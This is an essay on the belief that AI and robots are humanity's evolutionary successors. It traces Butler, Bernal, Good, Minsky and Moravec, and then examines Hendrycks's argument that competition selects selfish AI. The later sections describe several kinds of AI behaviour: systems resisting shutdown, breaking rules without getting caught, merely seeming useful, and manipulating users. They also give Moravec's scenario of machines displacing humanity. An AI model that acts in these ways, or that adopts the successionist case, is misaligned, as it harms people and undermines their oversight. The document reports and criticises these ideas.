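# Robots and AI as the Next Step in the Evolution of Intelligence: Transhumanist and Posthumanist Arguments

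## The claim and its history

Some roboticists, AI researchers and philosophers believe that intelligent machines are the next stage of evolution after humans. On this view, evolution produced animals and then people, people are now building minds of another kind, and those minds will develop intelligence further than people could. Many who believe this also think it would be good, even if humanity did not survive. The idea is more than 160 years old, and for much of that time it was discussed mainly by satirists and by scientists speculating outside their professional work. It now has a following inside the AI industry. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York on how to build a "Worthy Successor", attended by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

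### Four claims that people run together

The belief sounds like one claim, but it contains four:

- Description: machines develop in the way that living things do.
- Prediction: machines will overtake humans.
- Evaluation: it would be good if they did.
- Prescription: people should help this happen, or at least not resist it.

Someone can accept the evolutionary description of machines without accepting the prediction that machines will overtake us. Dogs and wheat have changed under human selection for thousands of years without taking control from people. Defending the prediction requires arguments about rates of improvement, physical limits, and whether people could keep control if they tried. Someone can also make the prediction without being interested in evolution.

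Of the steps in the argument, people tend to take the one from prediction to evaluation fastest, and it is probably the largest. An epidemiologist can forecast an epidemic without thinking it would be good. To call a machine future good, one needs a view about what makes any future good and facts about the machines, such as whether they have conscious experiences.

The prescription needs further argument, because bringing about a good outcome can still be wrong, for example if it means overriding what nearly everyone alive wants. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton as saying both that succession to AI is "inevitable" and that "we should not resist" it. But if succession were inevitable, resistance would be futile, not necessarily wrong.

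Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, offers a hostile explanation of why the claims often appear together. People who build AI mostly know the arguments that it is dangerous, but they also want to think well of themselves. A story in which the replacement of humanity is "desirable, heroic, or inevitable" eases that conflict. This is a hypothesis about why ideas spread, and Kulveit says openly that it does not address whether they are true. Kulveit also makes an observation that is more useful for judging the arguments. People who claim that the forms of succession likely to arrive if nobody prevents them would be good often retreat to the much more easily defended claim that some form might one day be desirable.

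### Succession, transhumanism and two kinds of posthumanism

A successor is an artificial being, or a population of such beings, that takes over humanity's leading role, whether or not humans survive. Succession is the transfer of that role, by any route. Replacement is succession in which humanity also ceases to exist. If machines ran the world and people lived on in comfort, that would be succession without replacement. Successionism is the view that succession would be good, or at least that people should not resist it. Someone can be sure that machines will take over without being a successionist.

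Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to exceed their biological limits. Vox lists transhumanists' hopes as radical life extension, cognitive enhancement and eventually uploading, which means copying or moving the organisation of a person's brain into a computer. Transhumanists usually want to survive the process themselves.

"Posthumanism" is a more confusing term. In the humanities it normally means critical posthumanism, a school that rejects the human as the centre and measure of value and knowledge. The cultural theorist Stefan Herbrechter, one of its main expositors, describes it in *Critical Posthumanism, Now* (2025) as a movement that plays with "postanthropocentrism", a worldview in which humanity no longer occupies the central position. His *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* (2026) distinguishes the posthuman, a figure, from posthumanism, a discourse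 that comes after humanism and not after the human. Critical posthumanism therefore doesn't depend on new technology being built or on humans dying out.

Speculative posthumanism, which the philosopher David Roden developed in *Posthuman Life*, is the thesis that technology could produce descendants of humans who are no longer human in any sense. A posthuman here is a being descended from humans, by biology or by design, whose capacities or way of life lie outside the human range. According to the summary in The Kurzweil Library's *How Human Will Posthumans Be?*, Roden complains that the debate over enhancement assumes our technological successor will be an upgraded or degraded version of us. We are not posthuman, so we cannot anticipate how posthumans would assess the world. The thesis is about what could happen, so it is weaker than a prediction, but if it is right, people should be less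 confident in judging the outcome good or bad.

Journalists use "posthumanist" in yet another sense. The Vox reporter sorts the symposium's guests into transhumanists and "posthumanists", by which she means people who want humanity to give rise to descendants that move beyond it altogether. Herbrechter classes this sort of posthumanism separately, as "popular" or "ambient", and says it circulates through news, images and techno-euphoric or dystopian scenarios. A critical posthumanist, by contrast, may well dislike the idea of a worthy successor, because it keeps the old hierarchy and only replaces the human at the top with a superior machine.

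### From Butler to Minsky

The earliest text still cited in this debate is *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Samuel Butler, later famous as a novelist, wrote it under the name "Cellarius". The Press printed it on 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

Butler describes machines as a new "mechanical kingdom" that follows the animals, as animals followed plants and plants developed from minerals. Its common ancestor is the lever, and the giant steamship Great Eastern is among its latest members. He argues that usefulness to man does for machines what natural selection does for animals. In his example, watches descend from the big clocks of the thirteenth century, and clocks will go extinct like the early saurians if everyone takes to watches. He writes that "we are ourselves creating our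 own successors" and predicts that their supremacy is only a question of time.

Butler's evaluation is glowing and hard to read as sincere. He writes that the machines will be free of envy, avarice and guilt, and that humans will be to them what horses and dogs are to humans, probably better off tame than wild. He adds that meat-eating has, on balance, made the lower animals happier. One of his arguments does deserve to be taken seriously. Butler expects machines to treat people kindly because they will depend on people to feed them, repair them and help produce new ones. But that reason would no longer hold once machines could reproduce unaided, and Butler sees that this may happen, since people have an interest in bringing it about.

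Butler calls for "war to the death" against the machines. He wants every one destroyed, and argues that if this is impossible, that proves our servitude has already begun. Modern successionists share the description and prediction in this first text of the tradition, but they recommend the opposite. Butler later worked the material into his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872).

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the British crystallographer J. D. Bernal proposed, mostly in earnest, that people would turn into machines, whereas Butler had described machines evolving alongside people. A future human would spend sixty to a hundred and twenty years in an ordinary body, dancing and making love, and would then undergo surgery that Bernal compares to the chrysalis stage of an insect. The result would be a brain in a short rigid cylinder, bathed in fluid, fed by an artificial heart and lungs,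 and wired to whatever eyes, ears and limbs the work required. Later the brains would link up electrically into compound minds that outlived their members. Synthetic parts would replace the cells one by one, until the new life conserved "none of the substance and all of the spirit of the old".

Bernal's version of the claim is unusual because he thinks deliberate design will supersede natural selection but also insists that it continues evolution. He calls normal man "an evolutionary dead end" and places mechanical man more truly in the evolutionary tradition. An obvious objection is that the brain in the cylinder is still a human brain, and an ordinary person could work the same instruments by hand. Bernal raises a version of this objection himself and answers only that the body must become the limiting factor sooner or later. Mind and body evolved together, and Bernal admits that the psychological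 effects of separating them are unpredictable and "may, of course, wreck the whole organism".

Bernal gives the scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance". He does not expect everyone to take part, just as more fish stayed in the sea than ever left it. Perhaps a tenth of the population, scientists and those who think like them, would transform themselves. The rest might keep the Earth as a "human zoo", so well run that its inhabitants never noticed. Alternatively, there might not be room for both kinds, and the better organised beings would "reduce the numbers of the others". Bernal describes both outcomes in the same even tone, although the new beings would succeed humans without replacing them in the first and come close to replacing them in the second.

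He leans towards thinking that all this would be good. He thinks that transformed people will probably no longer treat happiness as the purpose of living, and he sees daring and experiment as central to what life is. But he doesn't prescribe the change. He ends the book by asking, without answering, whether we will turn away once we have seen where our powers lead, or whether our desires will change to fit.

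By mid-century, people were making the prediction without relying on biology. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, explained how this could happen. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument is fairly persuasive, though it assumes that each improvement does not become so much harder than the last that the process stalls. In a passage that appears in organism.earth's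 *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Good's work supports successionism less than his fame suggests. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued for building such a machine for the sake of human survival, opening with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He called it the last invention that man need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that people often omit when they quote him. In an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the outcome could be utopia or extermination and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human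 beings".

Good later changed his mind about part of this. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reports autobiographical notes that Good wrote in 1998 for an award ceremony, where nobody read them out. In them Good suspects that the word "survival" in his famous opening should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. He held on to the prediction for more than thirty years but reversed his evaluation of it, which clearly shows that the two are separate.

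Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, is the only one of the four who sincerely makes every claim. *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994) begins with the limits of the body and brain. Natural selection favours early reproduction and does little for long life. Memory is also limited. In experiments that the psychologist Thomas Landauer reviewed, people never learned more than about 2 bits per second for long. At that rate, learning for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would yield about three billion bits, less than a compact disc held. Minsky proposes replacing worn parts, eventually including the brain, with artificial ones, and building minds that think a million times faster than ours. To such a mind, thirty seconds would feel like about a year.

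Minsky describes evolution as continuing by a new method, "unnatural selection", which can work towards explicit goals and pass on acquired characteristics. Biologists rightly excluded both from accounts of ordinary evolution. His answer to the title question, "Yes, but they will be our children", combines a prediction with an evaluation. He ends with a duty, telling readers that it is "our job" to keep the long labour of evolution from ending in "meaningless waste".

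The word "children", which Minsky takes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's phrase "mind-children", is important to the argument. For most of the essay, Minsky discusses people who replace their own brains piece by piece. If that works, those people survive, and nobody inherits anything from them. By the end he is discussing newly built minds, whose number and character someone has to decide. Those minds would be heirs, and their builder could still be dead. The shift makes succession more appealing by associating it with the transhumanist promise of a longer and wiser life for you, which succession does not offer. Minsky gives the distinction little weight, writing that it makes little sense to think in terms of "us" and "them", but readers who expect to be among the "us" may want a fuller argument.

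In 1994 he could still write that when anything goes slightly wrong in a program, the machine halts or produces worthless results, whereas a person tries another approach. That contrast is now weaker. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, which he had found working with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and is probably longer than all the Lean code that humans have ever written. By the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed with several checking programs that the steps were valid. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York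 University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, that was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September. Mathematics is only one intellectual activity, and Good's definition requires all of them. Still, a machine that helps to settle the most famous problem in a subject makes his prediction much harder to dismiss as science fiction. Some of the people now building such machines would accept replacement too. Over drinks after the New York symposium, a researcher from one of the major AI companies told the Vox reporter that it would be fine if humans did not survive at all, because AIs learned from human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

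## Hans Moravec's robots as children of the mind

Minsky took the phrase "mind-children" from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec had helped design planetary rovers for NASA as a doctoral student at Stanford. He made his case for succession in the book *Mind Children* (1988) and the article *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993). There is much more to check in his case than in Good's rough date for the ultraintelligent machine, because Moravec offered a calculation, a timetable and a plan for what people would do afterwards.

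*All quotes from Hans Moravec's*, on organism.earth, contains the core of the book's argument. Our distant ancestors passed on almost everything that defined them through their genes. Humans also pass on a growing body of information in nervous systems, libraries and computers, and machines do more of the work of maintaining it every year. Moravec thinks machines will eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Culture will then no longer need human bodies, and our DNA "will find itself out of a job". This depends on machines becoming able to do whatever a human can do, and Moravec's calculation was meant to estimate when that would happen.

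### How much computing a brain needs

Moravec started with the retina, the major circuit of the human nervous system that scientists understood best. He explains the calculation in *Rise of the Robots*, an article from about 1999. The retina divides the image into about a million small regions and checks each one for an edge or a movement about ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second. He knew from long experience with robot vision that a program needs at least a hundred instructions for each detection. A computer therefore needs about a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), to do the retina's job.

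He then scaled up from the retina to the whole brain. This is the weakest step, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as a thin, specialised patch of tissue at the back of the eye. The result also depends on how one measures size. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he explains that for *Mind Children* he scaled by the number of neurons and got ten trillion operations a second. Later he scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion. An earlier attempt in the 1970s, which compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits, had given one trillion.

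But errors of that size matter less than one might expect. In 1993 Moravec estimated that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, or doubled about every two years. At that rate, a tenfold mistake in estimating the brain's computing power delays the result by less than seven years. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) he estimated that the brain was as powerful as a million personal computers of the time. A millionfold improvement would take forty years, so an ordinary personal computer would match the brain in about 2034.

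His earlier forecasts were much worse. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could produce the necessary computer in about ten years. By the end of the decade he expected it to take another twenty years, even with the kind of effort put into weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s he was predicting a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030. He made most of these changes because he realised that nobody was going to pay for a crash programme. After that he relied on the falling price of ordinary computers, and his date for the hardware stayed at around 2030 even when he raised the requirement tenfold.

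Moravec's doctoral adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked ideas. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought that researchers could evolve the algorithms once they had enough computing power.

### Moravec's paradox and the four generations

By 1965 computers could prove theorems in geometry and solve calculus problems about as well as a college freshman. A few years later, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected computers to cameras and mechanical arms. The best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed, doing much worse than a six-month-old child. Moravec told Platt in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 magazine profile, that his own robot of 1979 reached its destination three times out of four but took five hours to travel 90 feet.

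This pattern, in which tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines and the reverse, is now called Moravec's paradox. He attributes it to evolution. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain became extremely good at both. Abstract reasoning may be less than a hundred thousand years old. We do it badly, but until recently we had no machines to compare ourselves with. Seeing and walking feel effortless because everyone can do them, but they take a lot of computation.

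The explanation is plausible, though the early comparison put the robots at a slight disadvantage. Geometry and checkers have exact rules and tidy inputs, which a table full of blocks lacks. Programs of the period were also poor at reasoning about messy everyday situations, so some of the difference came from the kind of problem rather than from how long ago the skill evolved.

Moravec concluded that engineers should build minds from the bottom up, in roughly the order that animals evolved their abilities. He expected four generations of "universal robots", general-purpose machines that would run different programs for different chores, as personal computers do for different information tasks.

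| Generation | Dates given in 1993 | MIPS in 1993 | MIPS in about 1999 | Animal parallel | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Reptile | General perception, handling and movement |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 | Mammal | Learning from its own successes and failures |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | Primate | Simulating the world before acting |
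| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | 100,000,000 | Human | Reasoning |

If one corner of a kitchen is too cramped for a robot's program, a first-generation robot keeps failing there until its owner rearranges the kitchen or finds different software. A second-generation robot makes several false starts but usually finds a way, because separate programs reward what works and penalise collisions. A third-generation robot rehearses the job in an internal simulation and can get it right on the first physical attempt. It can also learn a task by watching someone do it. A fourth-generation robot can reason about its simulation, so a person can give it a goal as broad as "earn a living" and let it write the program itself. Each generation does on board the kind of computing that factory supercomputers did for the previous one.

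Moravec's 1993 figure for the human-class robot, 3,000,000 MIPS, looks too low. If one instruction counts as one operation, it equals three trillion operations a second, less than a third of the ten trillion he gives for the brain in the same article. It also doesn't fit his pattern of thousandfold growth every twenty years, or about thirtyfold every ten. The first three generations keep to that pace, but the fourth is only three times as powerful as the third. The 1994 version of the article gives 30,000,000 MIPS, which fits the pattern and is three times the brain estimate, so the 1993 figure was probably missing a zero. By about 1999 he had raised the requirement to 100 million MIPS, in line with his new estimate for the brain.

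### Retirement, exile and the long run

Moravec expected the robots to take over farming and manufacturing first, leaving almost everyone else to earn a living by entertaining or serving other people. But he saw that service workers depend on customers who earn money in the primary industries, and robots wouldn't buy their services. Money would accumulate in the automated firms, and in the extreme case robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could afford.

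Shareholders would still have an income, but Moravec doubted that a voting majority would tolerate a small class of idle owners. James Albus, who ran the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, proposed giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Moravec preferred to tax the robot companies and pay the money out through social security, lowering the retirement age until it approached birth. He called the result "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

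To show that people could be happy this way, he pointed to hunter-gatherers, who in a good location could find several days' food in an afternoon, and to the Gulf oil states, where foreign workers did most of the labour. The second example only partly supports him. Kuwait's citizens lived well on income they did not work for, but they also controlled the state, and their foreign workers were not vastly more intelligent than they were.

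Moravec had a plan for keeping humans in control. Companies would be able to own property and make contracts, as they can now, but only humans would vote. He had few qualms about keeping superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build them to enjoy it. Legislators would write the law into each company's software, as an elaborate version of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rules against harming people. The modules that planned a company's actions could be immensely powerful, since much simpler modules would decide which outcomes to pursue. Law-abiding companies would act together against rogue ones, and companies that grew too large would have to split up.

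The article contains a serious objection to this plan, though Moravec does not treat it as one. To win customers, companies would build ever more detailed models of human psychology and steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". These customers are also the voters who are supposed to write the companies' laws. If a company can influence what they want to buy, it can presumably influence how they vote on its taxes, unless the law anticipates every way of doing so. When Platt complained that each set of rules seemed to need another set to enforce it, Moravec agreed that the system was unstable and said everything would depend on how people built it.

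His strict rules applied to people as well. Anyone could improve their biology within broad human limits, but those who wanted to become robots would have to give up their legal standing as humans, including their vote, their income and their right to live on Earth. In return, they would receive enough money for a homestead in space and complete freedom there. Voters might let a copy of the person, adjusted to prefer staying, remain on Earth.

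High taxes and safety rules on Earth would push corporate research out to the asteroids, and some parent firms would eventually fail, leaving their research divisions with no owner. Moravec calls both these divisions and the ex-humans "Exes". They would redesign themselves repeatedly, trade inventions and sometimes merge. The laws built into the former companies would matter less and less as the companies altered themselves with no human voters to direct them. Its neighbours would probably eat an Ex that fell behind and use its matter, energy and useful thoughts. Moravec writes that this may routinely happen to humans who wait too long before leaving Earth.

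Moravec expected some decency to survive. Exes would keep a slowly changing "constitution" of basic principles while their designs changed constantly. Selection would favour constitutions that made them trustworthy, since beings that live indefinitely and remember billions of others have good reason to protect their reputations. This is a reasonable argument that Exes would treat one another well, but a much weaker one that they would treat humans well, because a reputation for honest dealing is valuable among those who have something to trade. Butler had expected machines to be kind to people because they would need us, but Moravec's Exes would have no such need.

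Moravec did not expect the people who stayed at home to survive for long either. He told Platt that the machines in space would expand back towards Earth and that humanity would not last long once they did, though the takeover would be "swift and painless". Afterwards the machines might recreate us in simulations out of historical interest. The comfortable retirement is therefore a stage before replacement. He thought this projection was at least 50 per cent probable.

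### The forecast in 2026

Computer hardware has improved roughly on the schedule Moravec predicted. A high-end graphics card now performs about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second and costs a few thousand dollars. These operations are not quite the same as the instructions Moravec counted, but by his larger estimate, computing power equal to a brain's is already on sale, a few years before 2030.

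Moravec's robots are behind schedule. His 1993 timetable places 2026 in the middle of the third generation, when robots should be learning household jobs by watching people, and the second generation might already have become the largest industry on Earth. In *Rise of the Robots* he still expected machines that could do almost any simple chore by 2010. A later timetable, *Robots*, moved them to 2020, but they are still not an ordinary purchase in 2026. He accurately described one product, a low vacuum cleaner that learns its way around the house and returns to a dock to recharge and empty itself. Other predictions failed outright. In 1995 he put European unemployment at around 15 per cent and said that it would essentially never reverse, but it later fell well below that.

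Reasoning has advanced much faster. Moravec expected it to come last in robots, though he also thought the conventional AI industry would have "quite superhuman" reasoning programs by the 2030s. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 suggests that his forecast was, if anything, a little cautious. Moravec's paradox has held up better than his timetable, since machines are still much further ahead at mathematics than at housework.

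His idea of how to get there has held up less well. He thought that the AI of his day had solved about a millionth of the problem and that robotics would make the fastest progress on the rest. In a discussion hosted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), he said McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by copying only the conscious surface of human thought. He argued that most of our intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second and terabytes of knowledge. He was right about the scale, but today's language models acquired much of that knowledge from writing, without first having a body. In 1993 he had imagined someone telling a robot that water is running in the bath, and the robot simulating the resulting flood. He allowed that a program might reach the same conclusion from statements about baths,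 but expected simulation to do it far more efficiently. Statements have turned out to be enough for a great deal when a model is trained on an enormous number of them.

Nobody had a comparable store of recorded movement for robots to learn from. Moravec anticipated this when he wrote that simulations good enough to train a robot would need a large, systematic effort to collect data on how everyday objects behave. He also understood why reliability is so hard. Industrial customers rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then fell down the stairs, and he set the commercial standard at six months without a serious failure. In 1995 an experimental vehicle from Carnegie Mellon drove itself for more than 95 per cent of a trip across the United States, but companies took about another 25 years to offer the public rides with nobody at the wheel. Errors are harder to tolerate in a robot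 that could drop a child than in a program that writes proofs, since a mathematician can discard a bad proof and ask for another.

Moravec acknowledged that if his main assumption was wrong, people would someday find skills that no robot could manage, even with enough computing power to match a whole brain. It is too early to say that this has happened. But computers with the power he assigned to a lizard have been cheap for about twenty years, and robots still lack a lizard's general ability to get around. Either he underestimated the computing power needed to match nerve tissue, or computing power was never the main obstacle. The second seems likelier, because laboratories could always have connected a robot to a bigger computer, so McCarthy may have had the stronger argument, at least about robots.

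### Parents who fade away

Whether succession would be good is a separate question, which Moravec answers by comparing the robots to children. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec* he calls the machines "ourselves in more potent form" and humanity's best hope for a long-term future. He concludes that we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He told Platt that the robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents.

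The comparison has some merit. People willingly make sacrifices for descendants who will outlive them and hold values they wouldn't share. Parenthood also doesn't depend on genes. Moravec had no biological children but raised two stepchildren, and few people would say they were less his because of that. If care and upbringing can make someone your child, it isn't obvious why a robot couldn't be one.

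But parents die because their bodies wear out, and they would die even if they had no children. Until then the generations live side by side. A son who took over his mother's house and let her starve because she could no longer contribute would not be carrying on the family in any sense she would recognise. In Moravec's story, the successors cause humanity's disappearance, or at least take the resources that would have prevented it. Having children is also a decision that people make for themselves, and it doesn't commit their neighbours to fading away too. Moravec answered that the market would give everyone a choice, since people could decide whether to buy a housecleaning robot, and later a cleverer one. But someone who buys a robot to clean the bathroom has not agreed to humanity's replacement.

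The comparison also fits badly with the rest of his forecast. While people are in charge, the machines are property that we may keep in bondage and deny a vote, and they become our children at about the time they take over. By then, the most likely heirs would be distant descendants of research divisions whose parent companies went bankrupt, after countless redesigns that no human took part in. *Mind Children* describes the same event more harshly, with humanity "usurped" by its artificial progeny. For the family comparison to justify anything, Moravec needs to show that these beings would still have what people value in their children, which shared ancestry doesn't establish.

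Joseph Weizenbaum thought Moravec's idea was dangerous whether or not anyone could carry it out. Weizenbaum, who had fled Nazi Germany as a Jewish boy in 1936, was an MIT computer scientist famous for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. In 1990 he gave a lecture in Austria titled *Künstliche Intelligenz als Endlösung der Menschenfrage* (Weizenbaum), or "Artificial Intelligence as the Final Solution of the Human Question", which deliberately echoes the Nazi name for the murder of Europe's Jews. He quoted the passage in which Moravec describes humanity disappearing silently, like aged parents, with very little lost. Weizenbaum had read about 25 reviews of *Mind Children*, and he complained that they all asked only whether the plan was feasible. He said none had noticed that such a book could make even a nuclear war seem less terrible, since we were going to disappear anyway. He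 also recalled being the only person to side with humanity at a seminar some twenty years earlier, where Minsky and others discussed where their loyalty would lie if humanity and intelligence in the universe came into conflict.

People remember the Nazi comparison, which is unfair to Moravec in an obvious way, since he proposed giving people pensions, not killing them. Weizenbaum defended it in a later interview, *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence* (Pörksen). He did not think Moravec was a Nazi, but he said that Moravec and the Nazis shared a degraded picture of human beings and a fantasy of a perfect new man that ends with actual people gone. Propaganda that described Jews as vermin had made killing them seem acceptable, and he feared that describing people as nothing more than information-processing machines would make their end seem bearable. He accepted the description of people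 as information-processing machines as a scientific simplification, but objected to the claim that they are nothing more.

This claim about how ideas affect people rests on a single terrible precedent, and many researchers regard the brain as a machine without wishing anyone harm. Weizenbaum's doubts about feasibility also look weaker now, since he expected machines of this kind only in the distant future, if ever. But he warned against taking comfort in the machines' failures. When Pörksen suggested that the shortcomings of AI might restore people's confidence in themselves, Weizenbaum called it nonsense, because it still judged human beings by comparison with machines. Anyone who had based human worth on being better than computers at mathematics would now have to give up that view.

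## Whether machine development is evolution

Butler, Minsky and Moravec all described machines as evolving, but none of them defined the word. Biologists have a fairly exact definition of evolution by natural selection. Machines are worth checking against that definition because anyone who calls AI "the next stage of evolution" relies on the authority of a very well tested theory.

### The conditions for natural selection

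In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions that together are enough for natural selection to occur. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies them to AI:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
- Inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention: later individuals tend to resemble the earlier ones they came from.
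- Differences in reproduction: some variants spread faster than others.

The conditions don't require genes, cells or even life. Darwin worked out natural selection without knowing about DNA, and his reasoning applies to anything that varies and gets copied.

AI models meet all three conditions. Companies sell many different models, and customers adapt them to different jobs. Developers can copy a model exactly, and even when they train a new one from scratch, they reuse the architectures, data and training environments that worked before. Customers adopt some models widely and abandon others.

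But web browsers, which Hendrycks uses as an example, also meet Lewontin's conditions. Internet Explorer lost its users and died out, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Chrome, a rival browser. Nobody thinks browsers are the next stage of life, so meeting the conditions isn't enough to make AI the next stage.

Robots fit the idea of evolution less well because they are made in factories and have no offspring. Their designs are what vary and get copied. *Embodied artificial evolution*, a 2012 paper, proposes populations of physical objects that would themselves reproduce and undergo selection, though people would still engineer the rules for both. *Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper on the ethics of the idea, argues that such robots could do serious harm with only animal-level intelligence, particularly if many of them cooperated as ants and wasps do.

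Meeting the conditions is also a matter of degree. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Friederich compare AI with typical cases of biological evolution, where variation is blind, changes are mostly small, and traits pass from parents to offspring. AI engineers choose changes with some idea of their effects, sometimes replace a whole design at once, and borrow freely from competitors, which mixes lineages. This mixing may not be reassuring. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes that bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different lineages and evolve faster as a result.

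It is also unclear what counts as an individual. The biologist Paul Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes current AI systems as having "persistence without descent". A company retrains and updates a system, which keeps its improvements without having offspring. This looks more like the inheritance of acquired characteristics, associated with Darwin's predecessor Lamarck. Counting every running copy as an individual would give a huge population, but the copies of a given model are identical, so selection has no variation to act on. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, similarly argues that AI has few or none of the usual ingredients of natural selection, such as large populations of variants, a regular supply of real novelty, and generations that die.

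Selection can still occur when designers choose the changes. Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with breeders, who choose which animals reproduce. Their choices affect what kind of animal they get, and most of the recent argument about AI concerns whether people still make comparable choices.

### Why competition might favour selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends this. Similarly, a male lion that kills another male's cubs leaves more offspring of his own without understanding genetics.

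The argument starts with competition between companies and between armies. They hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper and faster than people, and anyone who refuses falls behind. Some will loosen the rules they give their AIs. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to earn more, and its owner's rivals will copy it. AIs that firms can't easily switch off will tend to last longer. An AI that merely seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful. A careful developer can build an honest agent, but that doesn't help much if customers switch to less honest ones.

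Animals evolve to help one another, mostly when they share genes or can expect something in return. Hendrycks doubts that either condition will protect humans, since advanced AIs would not be related to us and we would have little to offer them.

Selection can work quickly. Suppose businesses use 100 copies of a customer-service agent, 10 of which are a new variant. In each round, every copy of the new variant is replaced by 1.5 copies on average, and every old copy by one. After one round there are 15 new copies and 90 old ones, so the new variant's share has risen from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent. It passes half in the sixth round and reaches 86.5 per cent after the tenth, when there are about 577 new copies and still 90 old ones. After *n* rounds, the share is 10 × 1.5ⁿ divided by (10 × 1.5ⁿ + 90).

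The Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread, gives the same answer. When copying is perfect, the change in a trait's frequency equals the covariance between the trait and the number of copies, divided by the average number of copies. In the first round, that is 0.045 divided by 1.05, or about 4.3 percentage points.

This calculation doesn't measure whether the new variant is morally better. The variant might be spreading because it solves people's problems or because it makes subscriptions too tedious to cancel, and the result is 86.5 per cent either way. In biology, "fitter" means something close to "more copied", and it is misleading to read anything else into the word.

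The calculation also holds only if the advantage lasts. After three rounds, when the variant has 27 per cent of the market, the developers could notice what it is doing and stop copying it.

### Breeding and going feral

Boudry and Friederich base their objection to Hendrycks on this kind of intervention. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how much they reproduce, and people have bred many of them to be gentle and obedient, because owners usually don't breed dogs that bite them. They think Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that follow only for a narrower kind, in which nobody chooses what reproduces.

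This seems right as a criticism of the general argument. It doesn't show that AI is safe, and Boudry and Friederich don't claim it does. People breed some dogs to fight, and an army could likewise select its AI for killing. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AIs went feral, meaning that they copied themselves and competed for resources without human supervision.

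Darwin distinguished deliberate breeding from the intermediate case of "unconscious selection", in which people favour certain animals without planning to change the breed. A company does something similar when it keeps whichever chatbot holds customers' attention longest, and it may end up with a manipulative chatbot that nobody asked for. Boudry attributes this kind of harm to human motives such as profit. That is true, but the explanation doesn't help much if the people with those motives never see the trait they are selecting.

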